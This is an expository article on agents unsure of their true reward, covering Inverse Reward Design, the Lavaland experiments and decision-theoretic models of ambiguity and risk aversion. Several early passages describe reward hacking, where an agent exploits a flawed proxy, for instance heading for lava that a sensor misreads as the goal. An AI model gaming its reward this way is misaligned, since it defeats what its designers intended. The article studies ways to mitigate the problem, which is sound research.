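# Ambiguity aversion about which reward is true, and risk aversion about outcomes

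## Why would an agent be unsure of its own reward?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by collecting a numerical reward. People write or train the function that computes this reward, and the result is rarely exactly what they want. One response is to build an agent that treats the written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted and assigns a probability to each thing the designer may have meant. Such an agent can be unsure both what will happen when it acts and how good the result would be. Decision theory has a separate name for caution about each. Risk aversion is caution about gambles with known odds, while ambiguity aversion is caution about options whose odds (or, here, whose reward function) are in doubt.

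The usual model of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function that assigns a number to each state, and a horizon, the number of steps before the task ends. A policy is a rule that picks an action (or a probability for each action) in every state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that occurs, and the sum of the rewards along it is the return. Because of chance, one policy can produce many trajectories, so the natural score for a policy π is its average return, written V_θ(π), where θ denotes the reward function.

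*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from a gap in the MDP formalism, which defines the best behaviour for any reward function but does not specify where that function came from.

### The proxy and the true reward

The proxy reward is the function the designer wrote or trained, while the true reward, which the agent never observes, captures what she wants. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), proxies are mainly either handcrafted by designers or inferred by learning algorithms from human feedback that may be noisy or inconsistent. Handcrafting tends to be a loop in which the designer specifies a proxy, trains an agent, watches what it does and edits the function to remove incentives that led to unwanted behavior (*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, 2025).

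*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of what that loop can miss. Alice wants a program to book her flights. She likes cheap ones, but she would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid a red-eye, a flight with an overnight leg. Her first proxy penalises only price, and the program picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty of 5 per stop, the program switches to the $7 nonstop, and she stops there. She hasn't penalised red-eyes because the program never wrongly chose one while she was watching, so on the next set of flights it buys the cheaper red-eye.

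An agent is reward hacking when it earns a high proxy reward through behaviour that the true reward ranks low. People first studied the problem in small environments, but it also occurs in language models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, traces it there to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the survey's account, a high proxy score goes with real quality early in training, but further optimisation pushes the model towards unusual outputs for which it no longer does. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) concludes from its collection of reward hacking cases that new objectives "should remain untrusted even after extensive experimentation".

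Distrust alone does not tell an agent what to do, though. It needs some account of which parts of the proxy to distrust.

### Inferring the true reward from the proxy

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate one reason with an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot, Rob, to reach a target over ground she expects to be dirt and grass. She rewards Rob for reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. Rob then encounters lava. Alice's proxy reward has no sensible value for lava, so a robot that maximises it literally may drive straight in.

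The proposal rests on the single assumption that designers are more likely to choose a proxy the better the behaviour it produces in the training environment, as judged by the true reward. Alice's choice of proxy is therefore good evidence about dirt and grass, which she tested, but no evidence about lava, which she did not. The paper compares this to ordinary conversation, in which "some of the apples are red" suggests that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. The agent should likewise interpret the proxy by considering the alternatives Alice could have chosen.

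Stated as a probability, the assumption is

P(p | θ) = exp(β · V_θ(π_p)) / Z(θ)

where p is the proxy Alice wrote, θ is a reward hypothesis (one candidate for the true reward), and π_p is the behaviour that p produces in the training environment. V_θ(π_p) is then the average return of that behaviour as θ would score it. The denominator Z(θ) adds up the same exponential for every proxy Alice might have written, which turns the scores into probabilities.

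The parameter β measures how good Alice is at choosing proxies. At β = 0 she picks at random, so her choice carries no information. If one proxy leads to a true return one point higher than another, she is about 2.7 times as likely to write it at β = 1, and about 148 times as likely at β = 5.

The agent uses Bayes' rule to compute the posterior μ(θ), its probability for each reward hypothesis θ after seeing the proxy. It multiplies P(p | θ) by the prior probability of θ, then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

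The inversion cannot infer the weight of a feature that is absent from training, as a toy calculation shows. Suppose the training map offers a dirt route and a grass route, and Alice can choose between two proxies, one that produces each. Under one hypothesis, grass is bad, so the dirt route is worth 1 and the grass route 0. Under the other, grass is harmless, so the shorter grass route is worth 1 and the dirt route 0. Alice writes the proxy that produces the dirt route. With β = 2 and even prior odds, the posterior probability that grass is bad is 0.88. Now split each hypothesis evenly in two, according to whether lava is worth +10 or −10 per cell. The training map has no lava, so neither value changes any return or likelihood, and the agent's odds on lava stay even. Mindermann and colleagues list this as a limitation of the method, but it is also the desired result for an agent that is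 supposed to notice its own ignorance.

The computation is harder than in the toy example because Z(θ) sums over all possible proxies, and finding the behaviour each one would produce requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first sums over a limited sample of proxies. The second borrows the denominator from inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a reward from demonstrated behaviour. In effect, the agent works out how it would have behaved in training under the proxy, treats that behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it β times, and infers which rewards would explain the demonstrations.

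### The Lavaland experiments

The test environment was Lavaland, a grid on which the robot moves one cell at a time in any of four directions. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. Test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The measure was the share of runs in which the robot touched a lava cell.

Two conditions were proofs of concept, with features that identified the terrain directly. In the side-effect condition, the robot had an indicator for lava, but no training map had given Alice a reason to set its weight properly. The reward-hacking condition used two sensors whose readings matched for every cell in training. On test maps, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. If the proxy relied on the wrong sensor, a robot that took the proxy literally could head for the lava as if it were the goal. The inference gives both versions of the proxy the same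 probability because they would have produced the same behaviour in training.

The other two conditions replaced the convenient features with noisy 50-dimensional observations of each terrain type, and nothing in the robot's input was labelled lava. Alice's intended values were +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, the experimenters fitted a linear reward to 1,000 raw observations of these three terrains. In the other, they trained a classifier to sort cells into the three types and defined the reward on its output, so every lava cell was classified as dirt, grass or target.

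The robot that ran the inference touched lava less often than the literal robot in both proof-of-concept conditions, and the results were similar in the raw-observation condition. The classifier condition was harder for every method. A test map contains many lava cells and the classifier judges each separately, so it had a fair chance of mistaking at least one for the target. The classifier's nonlinear output also made it harder to find a linear reward that fitted the training behaviour and to determine how uncertain that reward was.

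These results date from 2017 and come from a very small problem. In the reviews published by NIPS (2017), one reviewer called the experiments "simple toy MDPs" and wanted a real task with a reward from a human being. Another asked what the error bars on the draft's main chart represented. The authors themselves cited as limitations their use of linear rewards and a model of Alice in which her errors are independent and never systematically biased.

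The comparison is also hard to interpret because the literal robot and the inferring robot differed in two ways. The inferring robot had a posterior over rewards, and it also had a pessimistic planner, which sampled reward functions from the posterior and looked for a trajectory that did well under the worst of them. The appendix gives two versions of the planner, one that takes the worst case over a whole trajectory and one that takes it step by step. The main experiment included no robot that had the posterior but planned without pessimism, so the results do not show how much of the avoidance came from the inference and how much from the planner. For lava, a short algebraic argument suggests that most of it came from the planner.

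*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) extended this inference by letting designers write a separate proxy for each training environment and multiplying the likelihoods together. It also tested the method on people, which the original work had not done. Across a grid-world study with 30 participants and a second study with a robot arm, writing separate proxies took 51.4% less time on average than writing a single proxy for all environments. It also led to 69.8% less regret on new environments, where regret is the return lost compared with the best policy for the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists the original method among earlier remedies, and instead trains a policy against a set of plausible proxies.

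### Why the average ignores the spread

Ratner and colleagues planned by maximising expected reward under their posterior over rewards. This means scoring each policy under every reward hypothesis, weighting the scores by the posterior, and picking the policy with the highest average. They noted that this procedure "disregards reward uncertainty while planning", and the appendix to *Inverse Reward Design* makes the same point.

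The reason is that a policy's value is linear in the reward. Write r_θ(s) for the reward that hypothesis θ gives to state s. The posterior average of a policy's value is

Σ_θ μ(θ) · V_θ(π) = Σ_θ μ(θ) · E[ Σ_t r_θ(s_t) ]

where E averages over chance in the world and t counts the steps. The hypotheses disagree about what states are worth, but they agree about how likely the policy is to reach each of them. The order of the sums can therefore change:

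Σ_θ μ(θ) · V_θ(π) = E[ Σ_t Σ_θ μ(θ) · r_θ(s_t) ] = V_mean(π)

The inner sum is the mean reward of each state. Every policy's average value over the hypotheses therefore equals its value under the mean reward function, so both rank policies the same way. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same linearity to prove that the optimal policy for the mean reward also minimises average regret under the posterior.

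Suppose Rob loses one point per step, a detour around the lava takes four extra steps, and the direct route crosses two lava cells. If lava is worth −10 per cell, the direct route is 16 points worse than the detour. If lava is worth +10, it is 24 points better. At even odds the direct route is 4 points better on average, so a planner that maximises the average drives through. The literal robot, whose proxy gives lava a value of zero, does the same, because the mean of −10 and +10 is also zero. The plan would not change if the two values were −1,000 and +1,000. The inference about what Alice had and had not tested therefore makes no difference to what the robot does about lava. A prior in which unfamiliar terrain is more often bad than good would change the plan, but only by lowering the mean.

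The result applies only to an agent that learns nothing more about the reward while it acts. If Rob could ask Alice a follow-up question before choosing a route, the spread of his posterior would matter even if he compared routes only by their average reward, because her answer could change his plan when the posterior is wide.

Without such a question, the spread can affect behaviour only if the planner does something other than average. The worst-case planner in Lavaland compares −16 with the detour's 0 and takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot that avoids whatever it cannot evaluate will also avoid a giant pot of gold. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, found a similar effect when he ran both sorts of planner on the same posteriors in a 12-by-12 grid. While the posterior was still wide, the cautious planner kept to routes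 whose reward it could predict and earned much less true reward as a result. The loss disappeared at about the point where the averaging planner also became optimal, once simulated answers from the designer had removed nearly all uncertainty about the reward.

### A known gamble and an unknown worth

Both of these papers call their cautious planners "risk-averse". The term is natural, but it covers two different situations, as a simple example shows.

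Suppose Rob has narrowed the true reward down to two hypotheses, θ₁ and θ₂, each with probability one half. He can enter a tunnel that is clear half the time. If it is clear, he reaches gold, which is worth 100 under both hypotheses, and if it is blocked, he gets nothing. Or he can pick up an unfamiliar object within easy reach. He is certain to get it, but it is worth 100 under θ₁ and 0 under θ₂.

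| Option | Average return if θ₁ is true | Average return if θ₂ is true | Average over the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Unfamiliar object | 100 | 0 | 50 |

Rob's uncertainty about whether the tunnel is clear is aleatoric, which means that it comes from chance in the world. It would remain even if he knew the true reward exactly. His uncertainty about what the object is worth is epistemic, which means that it comes from ignorance and that evidence could reduce it. One honest answer from Alice would settle it.

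The two also differ when repeated. Over a thousand independent trips, the tunnel will bring in close to 50,000, because good and bad luck largely cancel. A thousand of the objects are worth either 100,000 or nothing, because they all have the same value. A planner that maximises expected reward values both options at 50 on a single trip, so it has no reason to prefer either.

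## How does ambiguity aversion differ from risk aversion?

Someone who would rather have 50 for certain than enter the tunnel is risk-averse. Expected utility theory describes this with a utility function u, which measures how much she values each payoff. She ranks gambles by their average utility instead of their average payoff. If u is concave, each extra unit of payoff adds less utility than the one before, so she values a gamble at less than its average payoff.

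Suppose u(x) = √x. The tunnel pays 100 or 0 with equal chance, so its expected utility is ½ · 10 + ½ · 0 = 5. A sure payoff of 25 also has a utility of 5, so 25 is the tunnel's certainty equivalent, the sure payoff she values exactly as much as the gamble. The tunnel's average payoff is 50, so she would give up 25 on average to avoid the risk. If u were a straight line, the certainty equivalent would be 50.

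Expected utility theory rests largely on the independence axiom. Suppose someone prefers gamble A to gamble B, and a coin toss will decide whether she plays the gamble she picked or receives a third prize instead. Independence requires that she still prefer A. She would receive the third prize in the same circumstances whichever gamble she picked, so the prize should not affect her choice. The theory also needs a rule for gambles with several stages, called the reduction of compound lotteries. Under this rule, a half chance of a half chance of 100 counts as a quarter chance of 100.

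Rob gives each reward hypothesis a probability of one half, so he treats the unfamiliar object as a half chance of 100. If he applies u to his return, the object has the same certainty equivalent as the tunnel, 25, and a more concave u lowers both equally. Risk aversion, however strong, therefore gives him no reason to treat ignorance about the reward differently from chance in the world.

### Ellsberg's urns

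In 1954 Leonard Savage extended expected utility to events whose odds are not given. He proved that anyone who obeys certain postulates about choices between bets acts as though she had a probability for every event. His counterpart to the independence axiom is the sure-thing principle, which says that if two options pay the same amount in some circumstance, changing that amount in both must not change which option she prefers.

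In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg described choices that break the principle. Urn I holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and Urn II holds 50 of each. A person bets on a colour and draws one ball from an urn. She wins $100 if the ball is that colour, and nothing otherwise. Most of the people Ellsberg asked did not care which colour they bet on within either urn. But they preferred to draw from Urn II, whether they were betting on red or black.

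Suppose such a person did assign a probability q to drawing red from Urn I. A bet on red from Urn I then has an expected utility of q · u(100) + (1 − q) · u(0), while the same bet on Urn II has ½ · u(100) + ½ · u(0). If she prefers Urn II for red, q must be below ½. Black has a probability of 1 − q in Urn I, so if she also prefers Urn II for black, q must be above ½. No number satisfies both conditions. Changing u does not help, because the bets all have the same two prizes and differ only in the chance of winning.

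Ellsberg's other case uses one urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People commonly prefer I to II, and IV to III. The first preference requires P(red) > P(black). The second requires P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), which simplifies to P(black) > P(red), contradicting the first. The two pairs of bets differ only in what they pay on yellow, and within each pair that payment is the same, so the choices violate the sure-thing principle.

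Ellsberg collected his respondents' answers "under absolutely nonexperimental conditions", although a nearly identical experiment by Chipman had similar results. Some respondents, including the economist Paul Samuelson, kept to the axioms. Others violated the axioms and, on reflection, stood by their answers, including Savage himself when Ellsberg last tested him. Many people still chose Urn II when its ratio fell to 49:51, accepting slightly worse odds in order to know them. According to Machina and Siniscalchi's (2013) survey of the later literature, *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, such behaviour conflicts with the hypothesis that subjective probabilities can represent people's beliefs.

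Ellsberg used the word ambiguity for a quality of a person's information about the odds, which depends on how much of it she has, how reliable it is and whether it agrees. He proposed scoring each option by

ρ · est + (1 − ρ) · min

where est is its expected payoff under her best estimate of the probabilities, min is its lowest expected payoff under any distribution she finds reasonable, and ρ is her confidence in the estimate. If winning is worth 6 and ρ is ¼, the four bets score 2, 0.5, 2.5 and 4, which reproduces the usual choices. If a sample from the urn raises her confidence to ¾, the scores become 2, 1.5, 3.5 and 4, so the preferences are the same but weaker. Ellsberg called this conservatism and distinguished it from pessimism. The person does not expect the worst. She acts as though it were somewhat more likely than she believes.

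### Maxmin expected utility

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) gave this kind of caution an axiomatic theory, maxmin expected utility. In place of one probability distribution the person has a set C of them, called priors, and she values an option f by

V(f) = min over p in C of E_p[u(f)]

For each option, she computes the expected utility under every prior in the set C and keeps the lowest. She then picks the option whose lowest value is highest. In the three-colour urn, let C contain every distribution that gives red a probability of ⅓, and let winning have a utility of 1 and losing a utility of 0. The lowest expected utilities of bets I to IV are then ⅓, 0, ⅓ and ⅔, so she prefers I to II and IV to III.

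Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened independence to allow this. They kept it only for cases in which the third prize is a gamble with known odds, and added an ambiguity-aversion axiom, under which a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. For example, betting on red and betting on black from Urn I are equally good. Suppose a coin, tossed after the draw, decides which colour wins. If the share of red balls is q, the mixed bet wins with probability ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½, whatever q is, so the coin turns an ambiguous bet into one with known odds. Mixing can never hurt a maxmin agent, because the minimum of an average is never below the average of the minimums, whereas an expected-utility agent would gain nothing from the coin.

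### The smooth model

In *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity* (2002, published in *Econometrica* in 2005), Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji set out to remove a difficulty in interpreting maxmin. If one person has a larger set of priors than another, she may know less, or she may know the same and be more cautious, and the set alone doesn't show which. If the set contains exactly the distributions she considers possible, using the minimum makes her as cautious as she can be.

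Their smooth ambiguity model values an option by

V(f) = Σ_p μ(p) · φ( E_p[u(f)] )

The person first calculates the option's expected utility under each candidate distribution p. She then applies a function φ to each value and averages the results, weighting each by μ(p), her probability that p is the right distribution. The shape of u expresses her attitude to risk, as before, and the shape of φ expresses her attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility. If φ is concave, she dislikes options whose expected utility varies from one candidate to another. For an agent unsure of its reward, the hypotheses θ replace the candidate distributions, and the policy value V_θ(π) replaces the expected utility under each.

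A convenient choice is φ(x) = −(1/α) · exp(−αx), where α sets the strength of the aversion. As α grows, the smallest expected utility dominates the sum, and the ranking approaches maxmin over the candidates that μ considers possible. Multiplier preferences are another middle course, penalizing each worst case more the further it is from a reference distribution.

To compare the rules on Urn I, suppose a person thinks it holds 20, 50 or 80 red balls, each with probability ⅓. Scale her utility so that winning $100 is worth 1 and winning nothing is worth 0. A bet on red then has an expected utility of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The second column below gives the known chance of winning that she would consider as good as the bet. The last two columns give the bet's certainty equivalent in dollars for a risk-neutral person and for one whose utility is proportional to √x.

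| Rule | Equivalent known chance | Risk-neutral | Risk-averse (√x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.500 | $50.00 | $25.00 |
| Smooth, α = 1 | 0.470 | $47.02 | $22.11 |
| Smooth, α = 10 | 0.305 | $30.48 | $9.29 |
| Smooth, α = 100 | 0.211 | $21.10 | $4.45 |
| Maxmin | 0.200 | $20.00 | $4.00 |

A bet on black has the same values, by symmetry. Urn II is worth $50 or $25 under every rule because its odds are known, so all the rules below the first row prefer Urn II for both colours, as Ellsberg's respondents did. A person can be risk-neutral and still dislike Urn I, or risk-averse and not mind the ambiguity. The maxmin values depend heavily on which compositions she considers possible. If she also considers that Urn I might have no red balls or no black balls, the maxmin value of either bet on it falls to zero.

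### Epstein's objection and the reply

The smooth model's main appeal is that μ describes what a person knows while φ describes how she feels about not knowing more. But choices between ordinary bets do not determine μ and φ uniquely, so Klibanoff and colleagues also consider bets on which distribution is right, such as a bet that Urn I holds exactly 20 red balls. They assume that people rank these bets by expected utility, with a utility function v that may differ from u, and obtain φ by comparing v with u. A person is then ambiguity averse if she is more averse to risk about which distribution is right than to risk in a lottery with stated odds.

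Epstein (2010), in *A Paradox for the “Smooth Ambiguity” Model of Preference*, attacked that assumption with a thought experiment. One urn holds a red ball and two others that are each blue or green. A labelled ball drawn from a second urn determines those two colours: r means one blue and one green, b means two blue, and g means two green. The second urn holds one ball labelled r and two labelled b or g in unknown proportion. Someone who makes the usual Ellsberg choices when betting on colours should also make them when betting on labels, preferring a bet on r to a bet on b, but a bet on "b or g" to a bet on "r or g". The smooth model rules this out because a bet on the label is a bet on which distribution governs the colours. Yet people know less about the label urn than about the colour urn, where the chance of drawing blue is at least one in nine.

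A variant challenges the separation of μ from φ. The label urn now holds 90 balls, 30 of them labelled r. In one scenario, a person knows only that the other 60 are labelled b or g. In the other, she also knows that there are at least 20 of each. A bet on drawing blue from the colour urn should be worth more to her in the second scenario, which is less ambiguous. But her probabilities for the three labels are one third each in both scenarios, so μ does not change. Only a change in φ could explain the difference, and φ is supposed to be a lasting trait of the person. Epstein concluded that researchers should not estimate φ from urn experiments and then use it to explain behaviour in financial markets, as several had done.

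In their reply, *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012) argued that Epstein had described the situation too coarsely. His states record the colour of the ball but not the label, so the model leaves out the composition of the label urn, and news about it cannot change μ. They let a state consist of both draws and used a label urn with six balls, two of them r, which leaves five possible compositions. A concave φ then produces the Ellsberg choices for both colours and labels, and more strongly for labels. Learning that there is at least one b and one g changes only μ, by eliminating two of the five compositions. With equal weights on the compositions and α = 10, this raises the value of the bet on blue from that of a known chance of 0.233 to that of a known chance of 0.296.

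Epstein had anticipated and objected to a richer description of the states. If the second urn exists only in a person's mind, an analyst can always redraw the states to fit that person's choices, so no behaviour could refute the assumption about bets on distributions. Klibanoff and colleagues answered that some of a model's implications may be untestable in one setting but testable in another. They also proposed fixing the states in advance by including whatever information the person has.

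The reply answers Epstein's example, since one φ now fits both scenarios. Both sides accept that the model can compare two people who have the same beliefs but different attitudes. They still disagree about whether a φ measured in one setting applies in another. That depends on the analyst correctly separating ignorance from chance in each setting, and people's choices may not show which is which.

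Rob's designer can write μ and φ into him directly instead of inferring them from his choices, but she still has to decide which uncertainty to treat as uncertainty between hypotheses and which to treat as chance within a hypothesis. Suppose she replaces θ₁ and θ₂ with a single hypothesis under which a fair coin determines whether the object is worth 100 or 0. The object's average return is then 50 under the only hypothesis Rob has, so his ambiguity aversion doesn't affect how he values it.

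The smooth model and maxmin give different answers in Epstein's other thought experiment. Two urns each hold 50 red and blue balls, and people who have never been in contact set their compositions. A person can bet on red from the first urn, bet on red from the second, or let a coin choose between these bets. Epstein thought the coin should add no value, because neither bet offsets bad news about the other. In their reply, Klibanoff and colleagues compared the coin to diversifying an investment across independent risks. Suppose each urn is independently equally likely to be 20% or 80% red. Either bet alone then has a winning probability of 0.2 or 0.8, while the mixed bet has a 50% chance of having a winning probability of 0.5. Under maxmin, all three bets are worth 0.2, so the coin adds nothing. Under the smooth model with α = 10, the single bets are worth 0.269 and the mixed bet 0.329. Klibanoff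 and colleagues cite an experiment by Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji (2011) in which ambiguity-averse people tended to prefer the mixed bet, though Mukerji also helped develop the smooth model.

### Halevy's experiment on compound lotteries

Epstein also charged that the smooth model ties ambiguity aversion to a mistake, the failure to reduce a two-stage lottery to a single probability. If a person were told that her μ was the true distribution, she would face an ordinary two-stage lottery with known odds. On his reading, her preferences would not change, so she would still value the bet too low. Klibanoff and colleagues denied this. In their fuller description, full information about the label urn leaves only one possible composition, and the model becomes ordinary expected utility.

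Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, had already tested whether the two go together in people. He showed his subjects four urns, each with ten red and black balls:

- Urn 1 held five of each colour.
- Urn 2 held an unknown mixture.
- For Urn 3, a ticket drawn at random from 0 to 10 set the number of red balls.
- For Urn 4, the ticket was either 0 or 10, with equal chance.

Multiplying the probabilities gives a one-half chance of winning for each of urns 1, 3 and 4. Subjects chose a colour for each urn and named the lowest price at which they would sell the bet. The computer generated a random offer, and the subject sold if it exceeded her price. This procedure gives an expected-utility maximiser a reason to name her true certainty equivalent. In the first round 104 people played for 2 Canadian dollars per urn, and in a second, more careful round 38 people played for 20.

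| Average selling price | Urn 1 (even) | Urn 2 (unknown) | Urn 3 (ticket 0–10) | Urn 4 (ticket 0 or 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 prize | $1.06 | $0.88 | $0.93 | $0.95 |
| $20 prize | $8.37 | $6.66 | $7.25 | $7.74 |

The individual answers are more informative than the averages. Of the 142 subjects, 23 reduced the compound lotteries, giving Urns 1, 3 and 4 the same price, and 22 of these were also neutral to ambiguity, pricing Urn 2 the same as Urn 1. Only six of the other 119 were neutral. If reduction and neutrality were unrelated, about 4.5 people in the first group and 23.5 in the second would have been neutral. Part of the association comes from 17 people who priced every urn at exactly half the prize, perhaps because it was an obvious round number, but it remained statistically significant in both rounds when Halevy left them out.

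Halevy sorted the subjects who failed to reduce the lotteries into two groups of nearly equal size. The first group valued Urns 1 and 4 about equally and Urn 3 differently. In the second group, prices tended to rise or fall steadily from Urn 1 through Urn 3 to Urn 4, as the smooth model predicts for someone who applies φ even when the odds of each composition are known. Only one subject fitted the standard version of maxmin, pricing the three urns with known odds equally and Urn 2 lower. Halevy concluded that a descriptive theory of ambiguity aversion must also explain why people fail to reduce compound lotteries.

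Later experiments found a looser connection between ambiguity aversion and failure to reduce compound risks. In *Experiments on compound risk in relation to simple risk and to ambiguity* (2011), most ambiguity-neutral subjects failed to reduce compound risks, and almost a quarter of the subjects who did reduce them were not ambiguity-neutral. These last subjects all came from the more quantitatively skilled part of the sample, so a failure to multiply probabilities cannot be the whole explanation. In *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016), most of the students and policy makers tested reduced compound lotteries with known odds when the probabilities were simple enough. Attitudes to ambiguity and to compound uncertainty were again related, but much more closely when the second layer of uncertainty was subjective than when its odds were known. This fits a distinct attitude to ignorance better than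 a general difficulty with multi-stage gambles.

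## When do the two attitudes choose differently?

An agent that is unsure of its reward takes two averages to score a policy. It averages over chance in the world to find V_θ(π), the policy's average return under one hypothesis, and then it averages those values over the posterior. The attitudes differ in where the concave function goes. A risk-averse agent applies u to every possible return, before it averages anything:

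Σ_θ μ(θ) · E[ u(return) | θ ]

An ambiguity-averse agent of the smooth kind applies φ between the two averages:

Σ_θ μ(θ) · φ( V_θ(π) )

A maxmin agent scores the policy by its lowest V_θ(π) among the hypotheses still possible under the posterior, instead of taking the second average. An agent with both attitudes maximises the nested objective Σ_θ μ(θ) · φ( E[ u(return) | θ ] ).

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, write down the first two objectives for an agent that does not know which MDP it is in. They describe the one that applies utility to the return as sensitive only to chance within each MDP. That isn't quite right, because the return also varies with which MDP is the true one. The variance of the return has two parts:

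Var(return) = Σ_θ μ(θ) · Var(return | θ) + Var_μ( V_θ(π) )

The first part is the average variance within a hypothesis, which comes from chance. The second is the variance of V_θ(π) between hypotheses, which comes from not knowing which hypothesis is true. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis use an exponential utility function, which, when the aversion is weak, amounts to subtracting a small multiple of the variance from the average. Risk aversion applies this function to returns, so it subtracts a multiple of both parts, while ambiguity aversion applies it to V_θ(π) and subtracts only a multiple of the variance between hypotheses.

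### Four options and two hypotheses

Suppose Rob has four options, and his posterior assigns probability one half to each of two reward hypotheses, A and B. The option Coin is the tunnel from earlier on a smaller scale, and Unclear is the unfamiliar object.

| Option | Return if A is true | Return if B is true | Variance within hypotheses | Variance between hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
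| Coin | 10 or 0, by a fair coin | 10 or 0, by a fair coin | 25 | 0 |
| Unclear | 10 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Mirror | 0 | 10 | 0 | 25 |

The next table gives the certainty equivalent of each option under five rules.

| Rule | Sure | Coin | Unclear | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Risk-averse (u = √) | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Ambiguity-averse (φ = √, linear u) | 4 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
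| Maxmin (linear u) | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Both (u = √, φ = √) | 4 | 2.5 | 0.625 | 0.625 |

The risk-averse agent takes Sure, which has an expected utility of √4 = 2. Coin and Unclear each have an expected utility of ½ · √10 ≈ 1.58, and they tie however concave u is, as the tunnel and the unfamiliar object do. The ambiguity-averse agent ranks Coin first, Sure second and Unclear third. For Coin, it applies φ to 5 under both hypotheses, so it doesn't penalize the randomness of the flip. The maxmin agent ranks the options in the same order, with values of 5, 4 and 0.

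If the posterior probability of A changes slightly, to 51%, the risk-averse agent prefers Unclear to Coin, no matter how concave its u is. The ambiguity-averse agent still prefers Coin by a wide margin, much as Ellsberg's respondents accepted slightly worse odds to know what the odds were.

Ambiguity aversion alone does not protect an agent from bad luck. If Coin instead gave a one-in-a-thousand chance of 5,000 under both hypotheses, its average return would still be 5. An ambiguity-averse agent with a linear u would therefore choose it over Sure, and would almost always get nothing.

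All of these comparisons assume that A and B measure reward from the same zero and on the same scale. This matters because adding 100 to every return under B would not change which options are best under B, but it would make the maxmin agent prefer Unclear to every other option.

### Tossing a coin and doing half of each

Unclear and Mirror fail under opposite hypotheses, so Rob can hedge one against the other. Suppose he tosses a fair coin to choose between them. If A is true, he gets 10 when the coin picks Unclear and 0 when it picks Mirror, an average of 5. If B is true, the outcomes swap and the average is still 5. The maxmin agent therefore values the toss at 5, although it values each option alone at 0. The risk-averse agent gains nothing from the toss, because it sees an even chance of 10 or 0, as in Coin, and values that at 2.5.

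Suppose Unclear and Mirror are two jobs, and spending half the time on a job earns half its reward. If Rob does half of each, he gets 5 for certain under either hypothesis. This removes both parts of the variance, so every rule in the table gives the split a value of 5 and ranks it above Sure. Tossing a coin to choose between the jobs removes only the variance between hypotheses, and replaces it with variance from chance.

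The maxmin agent adjusts the odds of the toss when its options are less symmetrical. If Mirror were worth only 6 under B, the best toss between the two would pick Unclear with probability 3/8. That toss would average 3.75 under both hypotheses, so Rob would do better to take Sure.

Raiffa (1961) used this kind of hedge to criticise Ellsberg's respondents. Choosing between red and black by coin toss gives a bet on Urn I even odds, so someone who has a coin has no reason to pay for Urn II. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, strengthen the argument by putting 49 white and 51 red balls in the known urn. Betting on the unknown urn, with the colour chosen by coin toss, wins 50% of the time, which is strictly better than the 49% from betting on white in the known urn.

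An ambiguity-averse agent is also harder to exploit if it can hedge. *Ambiguous Contracts* (2023) models an employer who leaves it unclear which payment rule applies to a worker. The employer can profit from the worker's ambiguity aversion only if the worker cannot hedge by randomising over actions.

### Does the toss come before or after the reward is settled?

Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, found three problems with Raiffa's argument. One is that Ellsberg's respondents could not always choose the colour, and a person who must bet on red has no reason to toss a coin. Another is that the argument assumes whoever tosses the coin will abide by the result.

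The remaining problem is that there are two ways to value the toss. Raiffa considered each colour of ball in turn and averaged over the coin. One could equally consider each face of the coin in turn. Heads leads to a bet with unknown odds, and so does tails, so on this view the coin has removed no uncertainty. For Rob, the two calculations are

min over θ of [ ½ · V_θ(Unclear) + ½ · V_θ(Mirror) ] = 5

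½ · min over θ of V_θ(Unclear) + ½ · min over θ of V_θ(Mirror) = 0

Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, call a coin toss ex post if it happens after the uncertain state is settled, and ex ante if it happens before. In their account, only an ex post toss hedges, because it evens out the payoffs across states. An ex ante toss always leaves the person with an ambiguous bet. Akita and Nakamura argue that it can even make matters worse. For example, if someone who knows little about Athens or Beijing tosses a coin beforehand to choose which city's temperature to bet on, she has to worry about both cities instead of one.

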